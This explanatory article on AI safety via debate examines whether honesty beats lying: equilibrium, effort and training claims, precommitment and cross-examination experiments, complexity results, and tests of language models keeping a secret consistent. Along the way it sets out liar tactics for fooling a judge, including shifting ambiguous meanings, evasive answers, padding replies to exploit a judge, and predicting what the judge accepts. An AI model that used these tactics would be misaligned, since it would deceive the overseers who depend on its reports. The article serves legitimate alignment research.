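# Whether honesty is easier than lying for AI systems trained to debate

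## The debate game and three claims about honesty

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check. Two AI systems argue before a judge, either a human or a weaker AI model, and training rewards the system the judge prefers. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* to get around a limit of ordinary training from human feedback, in which a system learns to produce answers that people rate highly. That works only as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Much of the hope for debate rests on the idea that lying is harder than telling the truth, because a liar has to keep a false story consistent under repeated questioning, while an honest debater can simply report what is true. Researchers disagree about whether this holds for AI systems, and about whether it would make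 training produce honest ones.

### The game

Both debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, see a question, and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge, who might be instructed to choose whoever said the most useful true thing, reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

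A debater generates its own arguments using its policy, the rule, stored in a model's weights, that turns what the model sees into what it says. Reinforcement learning scores what the policy does and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Debate training uses self-play, in which one policy argues both sides and so faces an opponent of equal strength throughout training. The Go program AlphaZero learned in the same way. For example, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a single Google Gemini model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize the solutions. A smaller model, whose weights stayed fixed, judged each exchange eight times. The solver's reward was *r*, the fraction of votes in its favor, and the critic's was 1 − *r*.

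The verdict matters mainly as a training signal. Beth Barnes, who ran debates between human players at OpenAI, told the interviewer Daniel Filan in 2021 that a single transcript gives little reason to believe the winner, because the loser may have missed the right objection. If the answers deserve trust, it is because the policy has trained for a long time against an opponent that finds such objections. After training, developers can skip the argument and ask only for the answer.

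Recursion lets a judge decide a debate about a question the judge could not have answered. The debate repeatedly moves from a claim to one of its disputed sub-claims, until the judge can decide. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. In a small version of it, Alice says there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. The judge can add, and can test whether one number is prime, but has no time to test a hundred. Alice must split her total into a count for each half of the range, say 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 upward. The upper half has only 10, so Bob challenges that count. They repeat this, and after at most seven halvings Alice is defending the claim that a single number, perhaps 91, is prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13, and Bob wins. If Alice had said 25, Bob would have had no wrong count to challenge. In general, *n* halvings are enough to check a claim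 about 2ⁿ numbers.

Most questions do not divide so neatly. In the paper's example about where to go on vacation, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. If both debaters are strong, the fact that neither mentions the beaches is some evidence that the beaches would not have changed the result.

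### Lying and refuting

The 2018 proposal's central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat whether this is true in any given setting as an empirical question. Their best-known illustration is a game for human players in which the debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge does not. The debaters may say anything about the photograph. Each may also show the judge one pixel, which they cannot lie about.

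Alice honestly says that the picture shows a cat, and that the center of a small rectangle she has drawn is the cat's green eye. Bob, who is arguing for a dog, cannot admit that the eye is there. He needs another explanation for the green, so he says that the dog is playing in grass and the green thing is a blade of it, which means he now has to account for the grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They go on like this until they disagree about a single pixel that Bob cannot plausibly explain, and Alice reveals it and wins. The limit of one pixel each hardly restricts her, because she can state the color of any other pixel in words, and if Bob does not reveal his own pixel to contradict her, he has in effect conceded the point.

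Bob's first lie forced him into a second, which then had to fit the rest of the picture. But he loses because of the pixel, and without it he could have kept inventing details. *AI safety via debate* states that the method needs this sort of evidence, because two debaters cannot usefully argue over a coin flip if nobody ever shows the coin.

The example is also weak evidence. The researchers played the game informally and found lying extremely difficult. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post that accompanied the paper, adds that the researchers usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information. They did this to be fair to the liar, because inventing a detailed lie is hard mental work. That is true for people, but a language model that easily writes detailed fiction may not share this difficulty.

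The central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The more familiar version is that lying is harder than telling the truth. That version can be true even when the central claim is false, because a lie may take more work than a true report and still be too hard for anyone to refute in the time allowed.

### Three claims

People who say that debate favors honesty may have quite different things in mind.

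The *equilibrium claim* is that honest play wins when both sides play perfectly. It is most naturally stated for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Irving and colleagues give a theorem for this setting, by analogy with computational complexity. If the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge is limited to quick (polynomial-time) computations, perfect play can settle every question in the class PSPACE, which covers whatever a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks one debater's answer without an opponent can settle only questions in the class NP, where a correct answer comes with a proof that is quick to check. The claim that honest play wins is weaker than the claim that only honest play wins. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* raises this point for a variant of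 the game that is not zero-sum: even if every dishonest argument has a sound rebuttal, every argument, including honest ones, may also have an unsound rebuttal that convinces the judge at first. Honesty would then be one equilibrium among several.

The *effort claim* is that, for debaters of equal and limited ability, a lie takes more effort to sustain than the truth. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) pointed out that the earlier theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, which left open whether limits would favor the liar. They designed games in which the honest side always has a winning strategy that takes only a polynomial number of steps, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. They present this as a formal version of the wish that telling the truth be easier than lying. The result holds only if the honest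 side can write out its reasoning, at whatever length, in steps that a careful human could have checked.

The *training claim* is that training finds honest policies more readily than dishonest ones. It is the only one of the three claims about learning. Irving and colleagues listed something close to it as a separate hope, that self-play would approximately find the equilibrium and stay near it. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) similarly separate the questions of whether the game's equilibrium is honest, whether that still holds for debaters with realistic computing power, and whether training has reached it. On the last question, they say that nobody yet has a robust way to show that a model has not passed over higher-reward strategies.

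Questions about whether a number is prime are enough to distinguish the claims. Suppose the judge can multiply and accepts only multiplication as evidence.

Take first a number that Barnes uses as an example, RSA-2048, which is the product of two enormous primes that are extremely hard to find. Under perfect play the honest debater names the two factors and wins, so the equilibrium claim holds. Real debaters cannot find them. The liar says that the number is prime and challenges the opponent to produce a factor, which costs one sentence. The honest debater knows from a standard test that the number is not prime, but has nothing to show this judge. The effort claim fails. Filan objected that a better judge could accept the test itself. Barnes agreed that this rescues the particular case, but only because the proof that the test works is short. With a long proof, the liar can say that there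 is a mistake in it somewhere. (Arguments for a false conclusion whose flaw neither debater can locate go by the name of obfuscated arguments.)

In a debate over whether 8,633 is prime, perfect play favors the honest debater, who also has the easier task. That debater only has to name the factors 89 and 97, while the other has to dispute a multiplication that the judge can do. Training can still go wrong, and *AI safety via debate* describes a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then one goes back to lying and wins for a while.

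Finally, suppose the judge has a blind spot, a peculiar twenty-word sentence that makes it believe anything that follows. Perfect play would include that sentence, so the equilibrium claim would be false. But finding the sentence might take longer than any training run. Until a debater finds it, lying about 8,633 is still more work than telling the truth, and training may well produce honest debaters. So a proof about perfect play does not predict what training will produce, nor does a training run that looks honest show that perfect play is honest.

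### What the reward contains

The opposing view starts from the scoring rule. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) defines the game formally. The world is in state *w*, the debaters Alice and Bob produce a dialogue *t*, and the judge makes one check on the world, with result *e*(*w*). Alice receives *u*(*t*, *e*(*w*)) and Bob receives the negative of that. A separate function, τ, measures how far the winning answer is from the truth, but *u* does not include τ, so the same dialogue and check result earn the same reward whether the answer is true or false.

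There is a simple argument that debate training has no built-in preference for honesty. Judge-modelling is the policy of predicting what the judge will accept and saying that. If its predictions are good, it earns the same reward as an honest policy on questions where the truth wins, and more on questions where a falsehood would persuade the judge and the opponent could not change the judge's mind. An honest policy never earns more, so the reward alone does not favour honesty.

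*AI safety via debate* has a section on why training an AI to be convincing sounds dangerous. It explains that debaters can't be rewarded explicitly for honesty, because nobody has a definition of honesty to score against. If the judge rewarded both debaters for seeming honest, they could collude on a consistent lie. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) adds that a system trained on human judgments might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people call best. The practical evidence so far is mixed. When Kenton and colleagues let their critic write at any length, it wrote more and more and won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long replies. They think that exploiting the judge is probably the default outcome unless the rules restrict the players. When they capped the critic's length, the judge stayed reliable for much longer than it did in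 training without a critic.

Defenders of debate reply that truth affects the verdict through the opponent. In the 2018 design, the debaters choose what to argue for, so neither has to lie, and Bob gains whenever he can expose a falsehood of Alice's. (The critic in the Gemini experiment, by contrast, gets a higher reward when the judge rejects a solution, whether or not the solution is correct.) The score in Go has no term for good strategy either, yet training on it produces good strategy. The comparison is fair only up to a point, because a debater can win by fooling the judge, while fixed rules determine who wins at Go.

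The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. A critic of debate can accept that if the judge and the game are good enough for the equilibrium claim to hold, a policy that says whatever wins will mostly say true things. The critic denies that anything else would make the policy more honest in cases the judge gets wrong.

### Honesty and accuracy

A policy that says true things because they win is accurate but may not be honest. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure honesty by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, and accuracy by comparing its beliefs with the facts. They gave each model a reason to lie about some fact, then asked about the same fact several times in neutral terms and took a consistent answer as the model's belief. Among 27 models of that time, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation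 of 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (−0.60).

*Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) defines related terms, calling a system honest if it says only what it believes and truthful if it says only what is true. Some philosophers think honesty requires more than saying what one believes. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) argues that it does, partly because a system could meet that standard by deluding itself.

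Even the thin notion of honesty is a problem for debate, because nothing in the basic game checks a statement against what the debater believes. Revealing a pixel or testing whether a number is prime only checks the statement against the world. An honest debater asserts only what it believes, with the confidence it has, but it can be wrong, and a liar can defend a claim that it believes is false but is actually true. If Alice and Bob both mistake a cat for a dog, Alice honestly says "dog" and loses to Bob, who lies and says "cat". Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, which suits their purpose of bounding a system's errors. Many debate experiments do much the same when they assign one debater the correct answer and call that debater honest, so their win rates measure how often correct answers win.

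## How commitment and cross-examination expose a lie

In the cat-and-dog game, Bob got into trouble because he had to stand by what he had already said. *AI safety via debate* also reports a small experiment that measures this disadvantage.

### Fixing the lie in advance

The experiment uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Both debaters see a digit that the judge cannot. One argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They take turns revealing single pixels from the inked part of the image, four or six in total, depending on the version of the game. Neither can fake a pixel, but each can choose pixels that support its answer.

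The judge is a small image-recognition network. The researchers trained it to name digits from four or six randomly chosen pixels, then left it unchanged. It was right 48.2% of the time with four random pixels and 59.4% with six.

The experiment tested the game with and without precommitment, a rule that a debater must state its claim before the exchange and keep to it. With precommitment, the liar names a digit before the first pixel is revealed, and wins if the judge ends up rating that digit above the true one. Without it, the liar wins if the judge rates any wrong digit above the true one, so it can in effect wait for the last pixel and then name whichever wrong digit the judge rates highest.

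| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins without precommitment | Honest wins with precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Moving second is an advantage, so the win rates average over games in which the honest debater moves first and games in which it moves second. Even with precommitment, the liar can choose any of the nine wrong digits, so the researchers played a separate game for each and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine lies worked. Precommitment still reduced the liar's share of wins from 40.3% to 14.8% with four pixels, and from 25.6% to 11.1% with six.

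Precommitment helps the honest debater because it then knows which claim it must refute. If the digit is a 5 and the liar has said 6, the honest debater can reveal pixels where a 5 has ink and a 6 does not. If the liar has not yet named a digit, it can claim the digit is a 3 if those pixels also fit a 3.

The experiment provides little evidence about the effort claim or the training claim. The debaters were untrained search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could look up how the judge would score them, so the results show something close to perfect play. Some of the liar's remaining wins also come from a quirk of the rules. The liar could easily pass off a 5 as an 8, probably because the honest debater could reveal only inked pixels and so could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

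A more serious limitation is that naming a digit leaves nothing else to specify. There are only nine possible lies, everyone understands them the same way, and none needs supporting claims. In an ordinary-language debate, a debater can commit to an answer at the start and still leave almost everything else open.

### The ambiguity trick

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates between people at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. The debaters argued about puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics* in front of judges who found the physics confusing. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. When the debaters could write whatever they liked, even capable judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably pick the right answer. The dishonest debater used this freedom to ignore questions, pretend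 not to understand them, or change the subject by asking new ones.

The team then made the debates recursive, so each round dealt with one disputed claim from the round before. A debater had 250 characters in total for a claim and its support. This made it harder to change the subject, but the short claims were ambiguous.

Suppose the liar wants the judge to accept a false conclusion Y, and argues:

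1. X is true.
2. If X is true, then Y is true.

The liar words X so that it has two reasonable readings, one that is true but does not imply Y and one that implies Y but is false. When the honest debater attacks the first step, that X is true, the liar says it meant the true reading. When the honest debater attacks the second step, that X implies Y, the liar says it meant the other reading. Both steps survive, although no single reading makes both of them true. This move is closely related to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under attack.

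The team's own example is about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a full tub. The liar argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. (Displacement is the volume of water that an object pushes aside.)

An example with made-up numbers shows what is wrong with this. If the ice weighs 900 grams and the air weighs nothing, they displace 900 milliliters of water, because a floating object displaces its own weight in water. At first, 700 of those milliliters are ice below the waterline and 200 are the air bubble. After the air escapes and water fills the hole, the ice sinks until 900 milliliters of it are below the waterline. The ice now displaces more than before, but the total is still 900 milliliters, so nothing spills.

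The claim "the iceberg's displacement increases" is true if "the iceberg" means only the ice, and false if it means the ice and the air together. The water would spill only if the second reading were true. The liar switches between the two, meaning only the ice when the honest debater denies that the displacement increases, and the ice and air together when the honest debater denies that the water spills.

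Honest debaters tried pointing out that the liar had changed the meaning of a phrase, which sometimes worked, but not reliably. The judge has to compare how the liar used the phrase in two places, and the honest debater has very little text to explain the difference. Recursion makes this harder because, as Barnes told Filan, a judge who sees only one small piece of the argument may not know that the phrase meant something else in another piece. The judge can't simply punish ambiguity either, since the honest debater's short claims are also ambiguous. Even for a fairly simple concept like displacement, Barnes and colleagues list several further readings of "the displacement due to the iceberg".

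The honest debater can also ask which reading of the phrase the liar meant. If there are only two, one clear answer in front of the judge may be enough to hold the liar to one of them. But if the phrase has more readings than the debaters have room to rule out, the liar will still have at least two left, and can choose between them after hearing the honest debater's objection.

### Questioning a saved copy

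Barnes's first idea was to extend precommitment to the whole argument. Each debater would write down every claim it might need and could then use only claims from the list. She gave this up as unworkable because an opponent might ask a debater to support any of an enormous number of claims. She told Filan that the solution was to question a version of the debater that does not know what happened later, and that this came from a conversation between Christiano and Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory.

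This is cross-examination, and it works as follows.

1. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater as it was at that moment.
2. Later on, the opponent asks the copy what the statement meant. The copy does not know which part of the argument is now under attack.
3. The opponent can put the same question to several fresh copies. The 2019 rules suggest about ten, with at most 200 characters for the question and 200 for the answer.
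4. If the copies agree on a reading, the opponent attacks the step that is false on that reading. If they disagree, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction.

The judge sees only the answers that a debater chooses to quote, not the rest of the questioning. Saving a copy of a language model is easy because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues noted in 2023, it is enough to ask the same model the question with the later messages removed from its context.

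In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks a saved copy whether the displacement includes the air or only the ice. If the copy says only the ice, the honest debater attacks the second step, because more ice under water does not mean more water is displaced in total. If the copy says ice and air, the honest debater attacks the first step, because the air escapes instead of sinking with the ice. A liar who knew which attack was coming could have chosen the answer that avoided it.

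A liar can exploit ambiguity even when counting primes. There are four primes up to 10: 2, 3, 5 and 7. To claim there are five, a liar can count three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10", so that 5 counts twice. A saved copy of the liar, when questioned, has to say whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If it does not, the second count is wrong. If it does, the ranges overlap and the two counts do not add up to the total.

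A liar might try to escape by having its copies choose a reading at random. Suppose there are two readings and each copy picks one by a fair coin toss. Whatever the first copy says, each of the other *k* − 1 copies matches it with probability 1/2, so the probability that all *k* agree is

(1/2)^(*k* − 1) = 2^(1 − *k*).

With five copies that is 1 in 16, and with ten it is 1 in 512.

The liar contradicts itself less often if it chooses between the two readings with a biased coin. If each copy gives one reading nine times out of ten, ten copies all give it about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). But then the liar has more or less settled on a story. The honest debater can attack the step that is false on the usual reading, and quote the copies if the liar switches to the other one. A less predictable liar would be harder to attack this way, but it would contradict itself sooner.

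Cross-examination therefore commits a debater to a whole argument, roughly as precommitment did to a single digit. Nobody has to write the argument down, because debaters are committed only to the answers their copies would give. The method relies on contradictions being a sign of lying, which is doubtful if an honest but uncertain debater can also contradict itself.

Barnes and colleagues thought the method looked promising in several practical examples. This is much weaker evidence than the win rates in the digit game, partly because nobody can save a copy of a person, so the researchers had to approximate the method with other rules. In one version, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can take the debate back to the round where the statement was made. The opponent then settles what it meant, and the debate continues from there. This depends on good faith, because a debater who is about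 to lose could keep going back forever. The researchers also devised a version for teams of two, in which a partner who has seen only the earlier rounds answers the same question, but they had not tested it.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

The theoretical case for cross-examination is stronger. Without it, debate with perfect play can settle the questions in PSPACE, which a computer can answer with limited memory but unlimited time. It can settle no others, because a computer with enough memory for one transcript can go through every possible debate in turn and find out who wins. Cross-examination extends this to the questions in NEXP, where a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check, though the proof's length and the checking time may grow exponentially with the length of the question. NEXP contains PSPACE, and complexity theorists expect it to contain much more.

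To see the idea behind the proof, suppose the liar gives a false result for a computation that takes 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion. As in the prime-counting game, the debaters can keep halving the dispute. In each round, the liar says what was in the computer's memory at the midpoint, and the honest debater picks the half that contains a mistake. After 40 rounds, they are arguing about a single step.

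This works if a debater can write out the full contents of the memory. If the memory is too large, the liar can give only a short description of the midpoint, and a huge number of memory states may fit it. The liar can then have one state in mind when the honest debater attacks the first half and another when the honest debater attacks the second. This is the iceberg trick with an enormous number of readings, and after a few rounds no manageable number of ordinary questions will make the liar commit to one state.

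Cross-examination gets around this with copies of the liar saved at the start of the debate. The honest debater can ask them for any single bit of memory at any step, for instance the 500th bit at step 300 billion, and they have to answer without knowing where the dispute now stands. Suppose the copies give one answer to each such question more than half the time. Together, these usual answers form a complete history of the computation, as if the liar had written it all down. Because the liar's result is false, that history contains a mistake. The honest debater knows where it is and steers toward it in each of the 40 rounds.

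The final dispute is about one step, which involves few enough bits for the judge to read. If the liar sticks to its usual answers, the judge sees that the step is wrong. If it changes one of them, the honest debater asks the saved copies for that bit several times and will very probably get an answer that contradicts the liar. If the copies have no usual answer to some question, Barnes's point about random answers applies, and repeated questioning alone reveals the contradiction.

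A debater can defend an exponentially long proof in the same way. Nobody writes the proof out, but copies of the debater can answer questions about any line of it. If the proof is real and the debater knows it, the copies will agree. Detectives use much the same check when they interview suspects in separate rooms. Complexity theorists had found the same jump from PSPACE to NEXP decades earlier, when they compared a single untrusted prover with several that cannot communicate.

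A simpler version works for computations short enough to write down. In the 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice writes out every step, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Alice's record commits her to every step before Bob picks one, and each debater needs to run the computation only once.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge can check a lie by reading very little. Suppose a circuit of about a million logic gates, each of which turns two bits into one, carries out a computation. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs, and since 2²⁰ is about a million, his pointer takes 20 bits. The judge reads the pointer, then Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. In general, the judge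 needs to read at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits for a circuit with *s* gates. The paper also proves that for every problem ordinary debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the size of the input. However, the debaters in this model have unlimited computing power.

Cross-examination can also deal with a lie in which no single step is clearly false. *AI safety via debate* pointed out that if a process involves chance, a dishonest Alice could choose each random outcome so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely improbable. In the 2023 paper, each debater asks a separate copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, and the result decides the step's outcome. As long as one of the numbers is truly random, so is the result, and Alice cannot control it. Alice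 could still misstate the probabilities, so Bob can stop at any step and have the judge check the probability she gave. The method is efficient only if small errors in these probabilities do not add up to a large error in the final answer.

### What the result assumes

The NEXP proof depends on the honest debater knowing where the mistake is, and that takes two strong assumptions.

One assumption behind the NEXP result is that the debaters have unlimited computing power, as in the 2018 theorem. The hope had been that real models would have internal shortcuts for problems that look impossibly long when a person writes them out, and could use debate to justify those shortcuts piece by piece. By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, considered this too optimistic. They concluded that if the debaters can do only polynomial-time computations, the judge can trust only conclusions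 in the class MA, a close relative of NP in which the quick check may use random numbers. So with realistic debaters, the theoretical gain from NP to NEXP mostly disappears. They had also run into the difficulty in practice, with obfuscated arguments.

The other assumption is that the honest debater can predict the liar's answers. The iceberg debate does not need this assumption, because the honest debater can ask questions before deciding what to attack. But nobody can ask about every bit of memory at each of a trillion steps, so in the long computation the honest debater has to know what the liar's copies would say. Barnes and colleagues justify the assumption by pointing out that the two debaters are copies of the same model, so each knows what the other knows.

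Two copies of a model can have the same weights and still hold different information at a given moment, because each may have used its computation on its own side of the case. The 2018 paper suggests a partial remedy, which is to let each debater see the other's activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it works. This should make deliberate lies easy to discover but not necessarily easy to refute, and cross-examination could then help refute them. But the remedy is available only when one developer controls both debaters. Two models from rival companies could question each other's copies, but neither could reliably predict the answers.

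Using copies also creates a problem for training. A liar does best if its saved copies all give the same answer and its opponent cannot guess it. But the opponent is a copy too. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other. Teammates lose unless they choose the same move, and they cannot agree on one in secret. Any rule that lets a player match its teammate also lets the other team predict the move. Cross-examination is meant to put liars at this disadvantage, but the researchers suspected that the game has no equilibrium and that training on it might produce strange or unstable behavior.

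The 2019 rules tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so a single proven lie decides the debate. If complete honesty beats every dishonest strategy under these rules, perfect play will be honest. But early in training both debaters may be lying, and one that starts to lie somewhat less may get no more reward for it, so training would not reinforce the improvement. Barnes and colleagues raise this worry themselves. Even if cross-examination makes honesty the best strategy at equilibrium, training could still fail to produce honest debaters.

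### Evasive answers

A liar can also refuse to choose between two meanings. When the honest debater asks whether the iceberg's displacement includes the air, a saved copy of the liar might answer that neither option is correct, or that the question is badly framed.

Barnes and colleagues propose that the honest debater rephrase the question to meet the objection and, if the copy still avoids it, quote the exchange to the judge as evidence of bad faith. They also argue that if a copy won't say whether some claim C is true, the liar can no longer use C, because the honest debater would quote the refusal. The liar has to assert something specific eventually, or it has no argument for its answer.

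This seems right for crude evasion. It is less convincing when the subject is hard, because some questions really are badly framed, and an honest debater should say so. The judge then has to tell a fair correction from an evasion in a field the judge does not understand. Barnes and colleagues thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat cross-examination.

A debater can also use evasion to force a draw. Barnes told Filan that the team worried about draws as much as about dishonest wins, since debates that always end in a draw are useless. A partial remedy is a fixed structure in which debaters state separate claims, object to particular ones, and move on to a single disputed point. Barnes and Christiano describe a later version of the rules in which a debater must also give up a small part of its score to choose which point comes next. An honest debater who knows where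 the flaw in the opposing argument is regains that score when the debate reaches it, while a liar who keeps steering toward harmless points does not. But an honest debater who knows only that there is a flaw somewhere may also keep losing score without ever reaching it.

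## How much of a false world a liar must keep consistent

Cross-examination catches a liar only if its answers conflict, so its effectiveness depends largely on how hard it is to keep a false story consistent. Many people think a liar needs a complete false model of the world.

A lying debater can't prepare just a few answers, because the opponent can ask about anything. Facts are linked, so one false answer changes what the liar must say about other things. The judge can also check some facts directly, so the false world has to match the real one on those facts.

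Most lies, however, leave most of the world as it was.

### A small lie and a large one

Suppose the opponent in a debate about the solar system can ask for 32 facts: the distance from the Sun, length of year, average speed, and number of moons of each of the eight planets.

A liar who says that Mars has three moons (it has two) changes one fact. The opponent may ask how big the third moon is and how far out it orbits, but the liar can give almost any answer that makes the moon small and faint.

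A liar who says that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, rather than the square, has more to keep consistent. Suppose this liar gives the true values for the planets' distances and the Earth's year. Gravity must give a planet on a circular orbit of radius *r* and speed *v* an acceleration of *v*²/*r*. If gravity is proportional to 1/*r*³, then *v* is proportional to 1/*r*, and the planet's year, 2π*r*/*v*, is proportional to *r*². Under the real law, it is proportional to *r*^1.5.

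| Planet | Distance (Earth = 1) | Real year, in Earth years | Year under the false law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 1.52 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 12 | 27 |
| Neptune | 30.1 | 165 | 904 |

The same happens to the other four planets. In total, the length of the year and the speed change for seven planets, and astronomers have measured all 14 of these values. A slight disturbance would also send a planet spiraling into the Sun or out into space, so the liar has to explain why the planets are still in orbit.

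Even this liar can tell the truth about the other 18 facts, and the 14 false ones are easy to work out because they all follow from one short formula. Defending them is harder, because they conflict with things the judge can look up. The liar could keep the real years by inventing another force that makes up the difference, but then the opponent will ask about that force. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) faced the same choice in *Believe It or Not*, when they tried to make a language model believe in inverse-cube gravity. They had to decide whether the Earth's year changes in the false world or some mechanism preserves it.

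### Consistent so far

A debate contains a limited number of questions, and a liar needs answers only to those. A debater's answers are locally consistent if at least one possible world fits everything it has said so far. They are globally consistent if one world fits every answer it would give, including answers to questions that nobody asks. A judge who reads a single transcript can test only local consistency.

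A liar can be locally consistent without having a story. Suppose a player claims to have picked a number from 1 to 8 but has not picked one. Asked whether the number is above 4, the player tosses a coin and says yes. Asked whether it is above 6, the player tosses again and says no. That leaves 5 and 6, and a third toss settles on 6. The answers never conflict, and each number had a 1 in 8 chance of coming out, as if the player had picked one at random at the start, so the guesser can't tell that the player didn't.

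Language models seem to play guessing games in much this way. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, discuss a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot agrees to think of an object. At the end, the user gives up and asks what the object was, and the chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the user has the chatbot generate that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. It never had one in mind. (It could have had one, if it had written the object down in a hidden note.)

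Improvising can even be an advantage. In a comment on Barnes and colleagues' writeup, one reader pointed out that a player with a secret word can switch to another whenever the guesser gets close, as long as the new word fits the earlier answers. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, measured the gain from this kind of strategy. They simulated Bulls and Cows, in which a host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, the host says how many digits are in the right place and how many are in the number but in the wrong place. The guesser always chose a number that was still possible. It needed an average of 5.92 guesses both against a host with a fixed number and against one that improvised fairly. It needed 8.37 against a host that always gave the answer that ruled out the fewest numbers.

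A liar in Bulls and Cows can settle on any number consistent with the earlier answers, but a liar in a debate has less freedom. It has to leave open at least one world in which its claim is true and which agrees with everything the judge can check. If the opponent's questions rule out every such world, improvising will not help.

### How often improvisers slip

To improvise without mistakes, a player has to check each new answer against all the earlier ones. In Bulls and Cows this quickly becomes difficult. The game starts with 27,216 possible numbers, and with an honest host the median count of those still possible falls to 3,864 after one guess, 542 after two, about 54 after three and 5 after four. Kocakir and Ugurdag found that a host that gives plausible answers but ignores the earlier ones has contradicted itself by the fifth answer in 79% of games. A host that takes the earlier answers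 into account 95% of the time has still contradicted itself by then in 12% of games.

In five games played in November 2026, ChatGPT's voice mode said each time that it had chosen a number. It contradicted itself in every game, first doing so between the fourth and seventh answers. The games partly test arithmetic, since a model that does have a number can also miscount digits.

Models do better with questions about ordinary things. In *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025), models chose a secret noun from a list of 80 to 100 and answered up to twenty yes-or-no questions about which categories it belonged to. Gemini 2.0 Pro avoided contradictions in 95.5% of games, the cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash in 91.2%, and the cheapest version, Flash-Lite, in 82.5%. If stronger models keep doing better, current ones should rarely contradict themselves in a game this short.

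Staying consistent is harder under longer questioning. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models to think of an object and then compare it with others, for example by saying whether it was heavier than an elephant. The test used 60 objects and up to 250 questions. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered about 75 questions on average before contradicting itself, and got through all 250 in 13.5% of trials.

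Huang and colleagues blame this mainly on the lack of a fixed object. However, GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 72.5% of trials when they told it the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings of all 60 objects by weight, size and so on. Most of its contradictions therefore probably came from plain errors, which an honest debater would make too.

### What copies of the same player say

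Questioning several copies of a debater tests global consistency, because the copies cannot adjust to each other's answers. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) used this method on models that were supposed to be holding a secret word. After four turns, they split the conversation into branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its word, and in each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the game so far. A model passed if it said yes to the word it had revealed and no to the rest.

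One paper tested four models in 50 secret-keeping games each. When the system discarded the models' hidden reasoning after every turn, as many chat products do, the models passed in only 2% to 12% of games. When it kept the reasoning, they passed in 82% to 98%. With the best method for keeping a short private note, typically under 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), they passed in 76% to 100%. The paper also proves that a player who sees only the public conversation cannot both leave more than one secret possible and always answer consistently with a single fixed secret.

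Questioning separate copies of a model easily catches a lie it improvises, unless the copies inherit a note describing the lie. A note such as "gravity follows an inverse cube, and everything else is normal" is short but determines the answers to many questions. More detailed stories may be harder to maintain. When Baldelli and colleagues had models play a patient with a secret illness, pass rates were only 16% to 82%, even with all the hidden reasoning kept.

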